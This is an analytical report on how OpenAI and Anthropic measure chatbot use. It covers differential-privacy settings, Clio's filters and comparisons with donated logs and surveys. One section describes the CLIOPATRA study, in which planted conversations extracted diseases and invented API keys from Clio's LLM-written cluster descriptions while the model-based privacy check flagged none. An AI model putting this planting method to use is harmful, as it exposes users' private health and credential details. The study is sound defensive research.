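The alternative is to ask users. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, 86% of respondents said Claude made them faster and 69% said it improved the quality of their work. The 69% isn't comparable to the 67% success rate, because it is a share of people rather than conversations. Someone whose work has improved overall may still get a useless answer in a third of their conversations. The survey also left out people with fewer than five sessions, who are more likely to have been disappointed.

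Anthropic already links survey answers to samples of each person's sessions, so it could ask people a few days after a particular conversation whether they used the result and how long they spent fixing it. Even a thousand replies would give a margin of error of about three percentage points on the share of results that people used. The replies would also show how often Claude had marked a conversation successful when the user had thrown the result away.

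## What privacy protection does to the figures

Before publishing, companies alter or withhold some results so that nobody can work out what a particular person wrote. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic use four kinds of protection, each against a different risk.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and other personal details | A label or summary that names someone | Recognising someone from their age, job and illness |
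| Letting no researcher read the text | Curious or careless staff | A model copying a private detail into a description |
| Dropping small groups | A published category that covers only a few people | Working out the missing number from the others |
| Adding random noise | Working out whether the totals include a particular message | Conclusions about large groups |

When a report leaves out small groups, readers can sometimes work out their size by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if Anthropic withholds the last category, a reader can tell that one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm unless it helps someone identify the user. Adding noise to the figures would prevent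 the inference, because the missing category could then contain no conversations, or three.

### How OpenAI adds noise

For version 1.0 of Signals, OpenAI used a standard called (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Imagine producing the tables twice, once with a particular message in the logs and once without it. The noise is random, so each run could give many different results. For any set $S$ of possible results, the standard requires that

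$$P(S \mid \text{with the message}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(S \mid \text{without it}) + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. OpenAI chose ε = 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.4. If you think there is a 1% chance that your neighbour sent a particular message about bankruptcy, the tables can raise that to about 7% at most. If you already think it is 50%, they can raise it to 88%.

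Those limits ignore δ, which allows a small chance of failure. OpenAI sets δ to 1/N, where N is the number of messages sent in the period. This is rather loose in theory, because a system that published one randomly chosen message in full would also meet that standard. OpenAI's system publishes only noisy totals, so it can't fail in that way.

The amount of noise depends on how much one message can change the tables. OpenAI produces 24 sets of figures, but some exclude each other, since a message can't come from both India and the United States. One message can therefore appear in at most 21 sets. In each, it adds to a single count, by at most 1.5 (the largest daily weight). The largest total change is

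$$\Delta = \sqrt{21 \times 1.5^2} = 1.5\sqrt{21} \approx 6.87$$

This is called the sensitivity of the figures, and it has nothing to do with a classifier's sensitivity. OpenAI then adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, to every count. The noise's standard deviation σ has to satisfy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) \le \delta$$

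where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

OpenAI gets a large discount on the noise because it samples so few messages. Even if you know that your neighbour sent a message, you don't know whether OpenAI sampled it. If $s$ is the fraction of messages sampled, OpenAI can keep its original promise while using weaker settings on the sample:

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{s}\right), \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{s}$$

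Suppose people send 75 billion messages a month, so that a sample of 100,000 contains one message in 750,000. Then ε′ is about 15.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4 messages per count. Without the discount, the standard deviation would be about 22. The next table compares the noise with ordinary sampling error, using 95% margins.

| Messages of one kind in a sample of 100,000 | Margin from sampling | Margin from privacy noise |
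|---|---|---|
| 32,200 | ±290 | ±5 |
| 500 | ±44 | ±5 |
| 25 | ±10 | ±5 |
| 3 | ±3 | ±5 |

The noise moves the overall work share by a few thousandths of a percentage point, less than OpenAI's rounding does. The noise matters only for counts of a few dozen messages or fewer, and sampling error already makes those unreliable.

### What the discount assumes

An ε′ of 15.4 would give almost no protection without the sampling, since $e^{15.4}$ is nearly 5 million. In the worst case, someone who knew every other message in the sample and was undecided about whether one more had been in it could use the tables to guess correctly about 92% of the time. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the likelihood that OpenAI never sampled the message.

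The discount holds only if OpenAI chooses messages at random, keeps its choices secret, and uses the right value of $s$. The sampling rate varied from day to day, so the safe value is the highest rate applied to any message, not the average.

Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. OpenAI has published figures for July 2024 from samples of 100,000, 300,000 and a million messages. If each release meets ε = 2, the three together might guarantee only ε = 6, which would allow a 1% suspicion to rise to about 80%. That is an upper limit, and the real loss of privacy is probably much smaller.

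These settings are for version 1.0. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the download page for version 3.0, gives no ε or δ and refers readers to a separate data dictionary, so the settings may not be the same. The number of tables one message can affect has probably increased, because version 3.0 has many more figures for individual countries. If that number doubled, with the same ε and traffic, the noise would be about 4 messages per count. The sample is ten times as large, so this would still distort the figures less than the noise in version 1.0 did.

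### Protecting a message or a person

OpenAI's privacy guarantee covers a single message, so it weakens as a person sends more. For someone who sent 300 messages in a month, the formal limit on privacy loss rises from ε = 2 to ε = 600, which is too high to give meaningful protection. Someone who asks about the same illness every day might need stronger protection.

Sampling still helps such people in practice. Version 1.0 sampled about one message in 750,000, so the chance that it included any of those 300 messages is about 1 in 2,500. A sample ten times as large raises the chance to about 1 in 250, or to about 10% for someone who kept up that pace through all 27 months of version 3.0.

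OpenAI has also made a stronger claim, in a preview copy of *Download data and methodology*, the methodology page for its February 2026 release, that noise stops "the presence or absence of any single individual (or small group)" from meaningfully changing the results. That is probably true for nearly everyone, but the calculation in the documentation proves it only for single messages.

It seems OpenAI could guarantee privacy for whole users with little loss of accuracy by considering at most 300 messages per user each month and keeping no more than one of them in the sample. By the same formulas, the noise would rise from about 2.4 messages per count to about 4. The cap would give the heaviest users slightly too little weight, so if they ask more about work than others do, the measured work share would fall a little.

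### Clio's filters

Clio publishes sentences that describe groups of conversations, and adding noise to these is harder than adding it to a number. Anthropic explains that such rich descriptions make formal privacy guarantees difficult, so Clio relies on practical filters. Claude has to leave private details out of both summaries and cluster descriptions, clusters have to reach a minimum size, and a model does a final check.

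Anthropic defines private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. To test the filters, Anthropic ran 5,000 Claude.ai conversations through Clio and scored how much private information remained after each step. After the last step, it found no clusters that contained private information.

Finding no leaks is reassuring about ordinary use, but the test was small because its effective sample size is the number of clusters. If the 5,000 conversations formed 100 clusters (a hypothetical number), the result would be compatible with leaks in up to about 3% of clusters.

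Four filters also help less if they tend to miss the same details. If each filter missed 10% of private details, only one detail in 10,000 would get past all four when their errors were independent, but one in ten would when their errors were identical. Anthropic lists correlated failures as a remaining risk, and they seem likely because three of the four filters are language models following similar instructions.

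### What CLIOPATRA extracted

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could defeat the filters. The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on conversations from WildChat and added 100 invented ones in which someone described symptoms and named a disease. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, planted conversations in the data, and then tried to learn the disease from the published descriptions. The researchers didn't attack Anthropic's live system or any real user.

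Someone who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone would have named the right disease in 22% of cases. The attack did better than that with every family of models used to run Clio.

| Models running Clio | Correct when the attacker always guessed | Attacker confident enough to answer | Those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
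| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, but Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The 17% figure is therefore a better guide to Anthropic's system, though it comes from a run on only 1,000 WildChat conversations. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases exposed fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's studies usually cover 250,000 conversations or more, so the rate there would probably be lower. But the 2% is only two of 100 invented chats, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

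The results for the final privacy check are worse for Anthropic because they don't depend on sample size. Annamalai and colleagues ran the check on 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them, and more than half received the best possible privacy score. The checking model's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common information.

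Anthropic's own definition of private information is much wider than the names, places and contact details mentioned in Clio's instructions. This weakens the possible defence that the instructions don't mention diseases. The researchers also extracted invented API keys from 56% of 100 coding requests. API keys are secret codes that let software use an online service, so they are clearly private.

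### Anthropic's reply

The researchers told Anthropic about the attack. By their account, Anthropic questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. Later, in August 2026, Anthropic published results from its pilot with outside research groups.

Anthropic gave the clusters to a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to require substantially more users per cluster in future.

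Both results can be right because they answer different questions. The Imperial team worked only from published results. In its threat model, the list of attacks it thinks it must guard against, Anthropic treats planted conversations as possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker wouldn't know which weeks Anthropic was sampling until afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be sampled and the resulting description get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations and could disguise a leaked disease as an innocent research topic.

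Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000 (an invented rate), there is a 99.9% chance that the target's conversation isn't in the data, and an attacker can't change that by planting more conversations. Keeping the sampling dates secret is a weaker defence for the Economic Index, because it has sampled continuously since June 2026. However, many of the Index's figures are shares of fixed categories, which are unlikely to reveal private details.

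The published clusters therefore seem to pose very little risk to most users, as long as an attack is impractical. By contrast, OpenAI's guarantee for a single message holds however determined the attacker is, provided OpenAI's sampling stays random and secret.

### Private alternatives to Clio

Urania, a system from researchers at Google, is designed to give Clio-style descriptions a privacy guarantee like OpenAI's. It describes clusters using keywords chosen with some random noise, so an attacker who sees a disease in a description can't tell whether it came from a real conversation or from the noise.

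Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania whose possible keywords were a list of diseases, which made it as easy to attack as possible. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. These settings are so weak that they provide almost no formal privacy guarantee, yet they worked much better than Clio's privacy check. With Qwen models, however, every confident answer was still correct at ε = 50.

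Privacy protection makes the results less accurate. Annamalai and colleagues report that even with weak privacy settings, Urania's results are substantially worse by several measures, including how many of the topics in the data they cover. This loss is hard to avoid because the noise added for privacy affects rare words most. If 20,000 people ask about tax, a little noise won't hide the word "tax", but a word that 15 people used can easily vanish. Like OpenAI's guarantee, Urania's covers a single conversation, so it is weaker for people who write often.

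Google apparently hasn't adopted this approach for ATLAS, its system for studying how people use its AI. According to Annamalai and colleagues, ATLAS removes personal details and then summarises conversations, much as Clio does.

Sampling might make Urania more practical. By the formula above, if Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000 and kept the selection secret, it could run the system at about ε = 8.8 and still promise ε = 2 overall. It could also use clusters only internally, to find categories missing from a fixed list, and then publish noisy counts for the improved list. That would give up Clio's detailed descriptions but keep much of its ability to discover new uses.

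### Small countries, languages and rare uses

OpenAI can include fewer countries when it publishes more detailed figures. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person, but has usable multimedia shares for only 126 and complete age estimates for 111. Privacy is one reason for these gaps, but small samples are also unreliable and some users don't state their age. As a result, the finding that older users' share of messages rose in "almost every country" leaves out many countries with few users.

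Small languages are missing from the figures too. Among languages with at least a million active users, OpenAI found that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage growth in their share of users. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers, so it would be excluded even if all of them used ChatGPT.

Rare uses can disappear from the figures. In version 1.0 of Signals, OpenAI combined uncommon work activities under "Other IWA" (intermediate work activity). A new activity would be hidden in that category until it grew past the cutoff, and would then seem to appear suddenly.

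Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums will hide more uses of this kind. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations, or about 190 in a study of 250,000. If Anthropic required at least 500 users per group (again an invented number), such a study could not report that category. The minimum protects vulnerable people's privacy, but Anthropic would need a larger sample to count them.

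### Labels that nobody can recheck

Anthropic says labelling errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. A badly worded question can produce a category that looks convincing but is wrong. Anthropic's guidance for researchers gives the example of asking Claude about each user's attitude to running. Claude would find an attitude in every conversation, and might decide that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford researchers' questions because it strongly suspected this kind of problem.

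According to the preview copy of its February methodology page, OpenAI checked its classifiers against human labels on WildChat, so the error rates may not hold for its own logs. Removing personal details may also add errors. If the software strips out the name of a user's employer, the classifier loses a good clue that a message is about work. Measuring this effect would require labelling the same messages with and without the details, which OpenAI could do with conversations from people who agree to it.

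Small details in the documentation become important when nobody can inspect the messages. The preview copy names gpt-5-mini as the model and gives a likely reason for part of the five-point gap between the 2025 study and Signals. For the study, OpenAI sampled conversations and took one message from each, so long and short conversations counted equally. For Signals, it samples messages directly, so long conversations count more. If long conversations are more often about work, Signals would show a higher work share even if messages were labeled the same way in both.

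### Whether users agreed to this

Even if nobody could ever learn what a person wrote, the company might still have been wrong to analyse it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump probably doesn't expect the question to be counted in a statistic about health. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to how companies use these conversations than to the text companies scrape from the internet.

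OpenAI says that no researcher reads the messages, that it shares Signals data in line with its privacy policy, and that it leaves out deleted conversations and people who opted out of model training. Anthropic says its privacy policy allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations, and argues that sharing no data would leave the public unable to see how AI is changing society. It also discloses on a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, that it can trace results to accounts in safety investigations.

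The public benefits from these studies, because without them there would be far less evidence about how people in crisis use chatbots. But a privacy policy is weak evidence of what users expect, because most people don't read one. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some users might find Clio invasive and lose trust in the company.

OpenAI's opt-out also makes users decide with a single choice whether models can learn from their writing and whether they are counted in statistics, though a person may be happy with the second but not the first. In its pilot, Anthropic took Claude Code conversations only from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but it mentions no such condition for the Claude.ai samples.

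A separate setting for research would be fairer. It would probably also improve the figures, because people who now opt out only to avoid training could be counted again. If many people refused both, the sample would become less representative, but the company could publish the refusal rate for each plan and country to show readers how much was missing.

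## Comparing company figures with logs collected by outsiders

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a classifier on the messages OpenAI used to calculate its percentages. But researchers who collect donated chat histories can read the conversations, ask the participants their age and run any classifier they like. The participants have explicitly agreed to this, usually for money.

### Logs that users hand over

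The largest collection is from *State of the Prompt*, a project run by Rutgers University's School of Communication and Information. Its panel is 73,852 people in the United States who opted in and shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The project's home page doesn't list a funder or the panel's recruiter. The recruiter matters because a panel of people who regularly take paid surveys would probably include fewer people with demanding office jobs.

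The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, which is about 52 conversations per adult, or one a week. The panel therefore probably has many light users, unless a lot of members joined partway through the year.

In the Rutgers labels, questions about schoolwork climb in late August, dip at Thanksgiving and fall by half over the winter break. Random labels couldn't produce this match with the school calendar, so it supports the trend. It doesn't confirm the percentage of questions that are about schoolwork, because a classifier that missed half of all schoolwork throughout the year would produce the same curve at half the height.

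In the Rutgers data, work is the main subject of only about one conversation in nine, even at its mid-morning peak. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's much higher figure of 32.2%, because Rutgers treats work as one of 28 competing subjects, while OpenAI classifies every message by whether it was for work. Rutgers could easily count a request to fix a formula in a sales spreadsheet under another subject.

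Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small tasks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the participants uploaded their ChatGPT histories, which held 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022. Before the upload, a script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details. Participants received a fixed payment of at least the local minimum wage for the time they spent.

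Two-thirds of the participants are men, and the median age ranges from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Participants had a mean of 162 conversations but a median of 60, so heavy users supplied most of the data. Everyone was an active ChatGPT user when they joined the study, so the sample excludes people who tried the product in 2023 and gave up, much as OpenAI's figures exclude people who deleted their accounts.

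*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans, whom the company Measure Protocol recruited and paid. The histories contain more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. The researchers split long sessions wherever the topic seemed to change, which produced about 395,000 "conversations" averaging fewer than three prompts each. A percentage of these segments would not be comparable with a percentage of whole ChatGPT threads.

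*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) relies on users' right under European law to obtain a copy of their data. It found that conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the chatbot quadrupled over the period. This somewhat supports one explanation for the rise in "expressing" in the four-country study, which is that chatbots increasingly prompt people to say more.

### The same topic labels on different logs

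The best comparison with OpenAI's figures is by topic, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's published instructions and its 24 labels. The table compares their results, pooled across the four countries, with the worldwide figures from Signals.

| Topic | Donated logs, December 2022 to February 2026 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
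| Seeking information | 22.0% | | About 20% |
| Writing | 21.5% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 8.5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Outsiders chose these participants and collected these logs, and practical guidance was still the most common use, with nearly the same share as in OpenAI's figures. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have produced its broad pattern by picking convenient conversations.

The near-perfect match for writing is partly luck. The donated logs pool more than three years of conversations, and writing's share in Signals fell by almost 13 percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026, so the pooled average could have been almost anywhere in that range. The shared trend is more convincing evidence that the two sources agree. In both, writing and technical help were the most common uses early on, and practical guidance and seeking information had overtaken them by 2025.

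Category totals can also match even when the uses within them differ. Of the four countries, India has the most tutoring and Brazil has the most health and self-care, both of which OpenAI counts as practical guidance.

The agreement is very weak evidence that the labels are right, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran the instructions on GPT-5-mini, the same model that OpenAI's February methodology page names. If that model misreads a certain kind of message, it will misread it in both datasets. For example, if it put a fifth of all information-seeking under practical guidance and made no other mistakes, both datasets would understate information-seeking and overstate practical guidance.

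| | Donated logs | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, measured | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance, true | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Seeking information, measured | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Seeking information, true | 27.5% | 25.0% |

Seeking information would actually be the larger topic in both datasets, but the two sets of published figures would closely match and put the topics in the wrong order.

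Human labels could reveal such an error, but the four-country study has none for topics. One of the researchers checked the purpose and intent labels by hand. The only check on the labels for OpenAI's topics was a comparison with OpenAI's published shares. Treating the match as confirmation of both the study's labels and OpenAI's would be circular. Having people label the topics of a few hundred donated conversations would settle more than having the same model label another 200,000.

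### Why work is rarer in the Indian sample

Work made up 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with 27% worldwide in OpenAI's 2025 study (rounded to about 30% in the announcement). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the difference to how young their Indian participants were and how many of them were students, but the two studies also differ in several other ways.

The two figures come from different classifiers. For this label the researchers used Anthropic's instructions, which offer a choice of work, coursework or personal use, while OpenAI's offer only work or not work. Coursework accounts for 20% of the Indian conversations. If OpenAI's classifier labelled one in ten of the coursework conversations as work, the Indian share for work would rise to 20.5%.

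The wording may also affect how gig workers' conversations are classified. Anthropic's label covers tasks related to the user's profession, while OpenAI's covers anything that is likely to be part of some work or employment. Someone who asks how to make money from YouTube videos may not have a profession in the ordinary sense. Online earning makes up 5.7% of the Indian conversations. Many of these already count as work, but if half count as personal and OpenAI's wording would make them work, the work share would rise by almost three more percentage points.

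Age probably explains only part of the 8.5-point gap in work use. About 52% of the Indian participants are between 18 and 25. In Signals, people aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, so the Indian sample has roughly 17 percentage points more young people than ChatGPT as a whole. If the share of use that is for work were 20 points lower among young people than among everyone else (an invented figure), this difference in age would lower the overall share by about three points. The difference between young and old would have to exceed 50 points to explain the whole gap.

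Occupation is probably more important. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that fewer people on Clickworker hold salaried office jobs, and that their work conversations are about CVs, job applications, client messages and online content. The study recorded age and gender but not occupation, so its data can't show how large the effect of occupation is.

India's income level seems a less likely cause. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 Bing Copilot conversations by 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. People in poorer countries used Copilot more for schooling and paid work, and less for leisure. The correlation between national income and work use was only −0.38, too weak to predict the figure for any one country, but it suggests that a lower income would raise India's share rather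 than reduce it.

A single conversation doesn't always contain enough information for OpenAI's classifier to identify it as work. Daepp and Slaughter addressed this problem by having a model summarise what each person's conversations revealed about them, then giving their classifier that summary along with the conversation to be labelled, which substantially improved the labels. For example, a shopkeeper's letter about a lease is much easier to recognise as work if the same person asked about stock and VAT the week before.

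Differences between users probably explain more of the gap than wording does. The relevant difference is mainly between people who do paid micro-tasks and other ChatGPT users, rather than between India and the rest of the world. A fairer test would apply OpenAI's instructions for identifying work to the Indian conversations and compare the result with OpenAI's figure for India.

Since the instructions for this label came from Anthropic, its figures for Claude.ai in November 2025 are a closer match in wording.

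| | Donated ChatGPT logs, four countries | Claude.ai, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 20.8% | 46% |
| Coursework | 19.6% | 19% |
| Personal | 59.6% | 35% |

The shares of coursework are almost identical, but work is more than twice as common on Claude. The wording of the instructions can't explain the difference in work, because it was the same for both. Different models did the labelling, but on the 194 conversations that a person also labelled, the researchers' model's most common error was labelling personal conversations as work, so correcting it would widen the gap with Claude.

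Signals does not establish whether ChatGPT's work share fell because new users wanted other things or because existing users changed their habits. The donated logs also provide some evidence on this question. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and other use has barely changed since mid-2024, while the work share in Signals fell by 19 points over the same period. This is only mild evidence against a general change in habits, because these users did little work on ChatGPT to begin with and their work share could not have fallen as far.

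### The AI Observatory and the 48%

The AI Observatory combines existing collections instead of recruiting people. Guo describes it in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* as a public platform with 24,521 conversations from seven datasets, all collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. About 5,000 people had these conversations with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab, lead the project. Reuel told Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' reports.

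The Observatory covers several companies' products with one set of labels, which no company report does. But it has an average of only about 470 conversations per model, so a category with a 10% share would have a margin of error of nearly three percentage points even in a random sample of that model's use. The conversations are not a random sample, because seven research teams gathered them for their own purposes.

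When the Observatory's researchers applied the Economic Index's method to their data, it filtered out 48% as unrelated to work. The Observatory counts both conversations and turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply). If the 48% refers to conversations, the method filtered out about 11,800 of them.

The method comes from Anthropic's first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), which was designed to measure the use of AI across economic tasks. That purpose justifies leaving out a conversation about a breakup. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an attempt by outsiders to build a similar index from WildChat, also leaves out such conversations. Before matching a conversation to O\*NET, it uses a model to check whether the request relates to work, professional tasks or a career. Without that step, the index might count a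 question about dinner as a cook's work.

The filtered figures describe only work-related use, and they mislead only when readers take them to describe all use. If coding made up 20% of all conversations and every coding conversation passed the filter, coding would make up 38% of the remaining, work-related conversations. Reporting this as 38% of what people do with Claude would nearly double the true figure.

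Anthropic no longer leaves out the rest. Personal use and coursework made up 54% of its Claude.ai sample for November 2025. That is close to the Observatory's 48%, but neither figure confirms the other, because a filter for occupational relevance and a label for purpose can classify the same conversation differently. The filter would probably keep the tenant's letter to the landlord, since editing documents is a common work task, while the label should put it under personal use.

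### Public collections of conversations

Researchers without a panel or a budget usually turn to collections that anyone can download. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes how the main ones were created.

| Collection | Where the conversations come from | Dates | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free site for trying and comparing chatbots | April to August 2023 | 1 million |
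| WildChat-1M | People who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for sharing their chats | April 2023 to May 2024 | About 1 million |
| WildChat-4.8M | The same service, with newer models | Up to July 2025 | 3.2 million after removal of toxic ones |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who posted their chats on a website | Undated | 77,000 |
| ShareChat | Public links to chats with five companies' chatbots | April 2023 to October 2025 | 143,000 |

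The age of the outside logs is a serious weakness. The LMSYS conversations are more than three years old, and even the newest collection ends a year before the latest company figures. Multimedia's share of ChatGPT messages has more than quadrupled since July 2024, for example, so researchers can't use a collection from 2023 to test a claim about what people do now.

How people came to be in each collection also matters. Suh and Chang took English conversations from three collections and had one model label them with the Observatory's categories, allowing several labels per conversation.

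| Share of conversations that include | WildChat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 33.5% | 42.0% | 57.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Adult and illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| Health and relationships | 37.3% | 35.3% | 36.1% |

Adult and illicit content is rarest in ShareGPT, where people choose which chats to show others, and most common in LMSYS, where many visitors came to test what the models would do. Anthropic saw the same testing in 2024, when it ran Clio on LMSYS and found a large cluster of extreme sexual and abusive requests.

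Other differences are partly due to conversation length, because longer conversations have more chances to include a request for advice. Suh and Chang's model could assign nine purposes, and it gave ShareGPT conversations 3.3 labels on average, against 2.3 in WildChat and 2.1 in LMSYS. ShareGPT users are also about twice as likely as WildChat users to extend an earlier task within the same conversation. Advice makes up 18% of all labels in ShareGPT and 13% in WildChat, so by this measure it is about a third more common in ShareGPT, rather than twice as common as in the table.

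In the row for health and relationships, the three collections differ by only two percentage points, but the figures, at about 36%, look high. The widest count from the Rutgers panel, which includes emotional support, was 22% of conversations. The Observatory's category also includes relationships, which may explain the difference. But a classifier that applies the label too readily could also produce about 36% in all three collections, so their agreement doesn't show that the figure is accurate.

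Two collections can have identical percentages in every category and still contain different kinds of conversations. Suh and Chang trained a program to guess which of two collections a conversation came from, based on the user's messages alone. They then selected conversations so that both collections had the same shares of every purpose, topic and kind of follow-up, and similar lengths. The program still guessed correctly 75% to 83% of the time, only three to six percentage points less than before this matching. People in the two collections evidently wrote differently, or asked about different things within the same categories.

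### WildChat against a company's own logs

Hicke and Tomlinson had access to both kinds of data at Microsoft, so they could apply the same labels to Bing Copilot's logs and WildChat. The percentages below are averages over the last ten days of each series, in late summer 2024 for WildChat and September 2024 for Copilot.

| User's intent | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 49.2% | 16.6% |
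| Researching something more complex | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 11.6% | 55.3% |

Microsoft's figures differ greatly from WildChat's on nearly everything, but most of the difference presumably comes from the products rather than from mistakes by Microsoft. Copilot grew out of a search engine, so many of its users were looking something up, while WildChat's users had to find a free service on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers.

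The newer WildChat release is also less informative about people than its size suggests. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its later months from prompts that repeat one template, for example to translate text or pick out names, so they dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. The Open Source Economic Index starts from the full release of 3.2 million conversations, so it may count one person's automated job thousands of times unless a later step removes the templates.

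The companies disagree about how these collections are skewed. Anthropic thinks public datasets lean towards casual use, while Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat has too many highly skilled "power" users. Both could be right, because each company compared public data with its own customers' conversations. WildChat may well look casual compared with Claude, where nearly half of conversations are about work, and advanced compared with Copilot in 2024.

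A difference between WildChat and a company's figures is only weak evidence that the company's figures are wrong, because the users differ so much. Agreement is somewhat better evidence that they are right, since two very different groups are unlikely to match by chance on many categories at once. For example, Anthropic found in 2024 that coding accounted for 15–25% of conversations in both WildChat and LMSYS, and that it was also common on Claude.ai. It is fairly safe to conclude that coding was among the main uses of chatbots at the time, but not that any one of the percentages was correct.

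### Surveys

Surveys can reach people who would never share their chats, and the better ones choose people at random. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Of those surveyed, 49% had used a chatbot. Among those users, 42% had searched for information with one, 38% had used one for work, 24% had made or edited images or videos, and 20% had asked for medical advice.

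Pew's figures are shares of people, so its 38% for work can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 32.2%, which is a share of messages. Together they suggest that OpenAI's figure comes mainly from a minority who ask about work often, since only 38% of users had ever used a chatbot for it. If these users send as many messages on average as everyone else, about 85% of their messages would have to be about work to produce OpenAI's figure. If they send twice as many, about 58% would. The calculation is rough because Pew asked Americans about all chatbots, while OpenAI counts ChatGPT messages from around the world.

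Surveys also have definition problems. SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026) found that 52% of Americans had used a major AI platform in the previous week. In the same month, Pew found that 49% had ever used a chatbot. The share who used something last week can't be larger than the share who have ever used it, so the two surveys must have counted different products or reached different people.

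The results for health conflict even more. ABC News also reports a survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 29% of Americans said they used AI at least monthly for health information and advice. Pew found that 20% of chatbot users, or about 10% of adults, asked for medical advice. Another 20% of users asked about diet and fitness, but even if the two groups didn't overlap, they would total only about 20% of adults. KFF asked about AI tools as well as chatbots, so some people may have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results.

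A survey is therefore too imprecise to show that a company's figure is off by five points, but it could reveal a much larger error. If OpenAI had reported that 2% of ChatGPT messages were about work, Pew's 38% would have made that very hard to believe.

### Web traffic

Web traffic data shows who visits a chatbot and for how long, but not what they type. For *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD.AI team used estimates from Similarweb, an analytics company that tracks the browsing of millions of people and also gets data directly from some websites. The team counted visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 37 countries from February 2024 to March 2026, treating anyone who visited more than one of the chatbots as a single visitor.

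On average, 28% of the population visited at least one of the three in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. Across countries, these rates correlate at 0.63 with a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and at 0.78 with Microsoft's estimates from its own data. These correlations show only whether the sources rank countries in a similar order, so they would be the same if Similarweb missed half of the visitors in every country.

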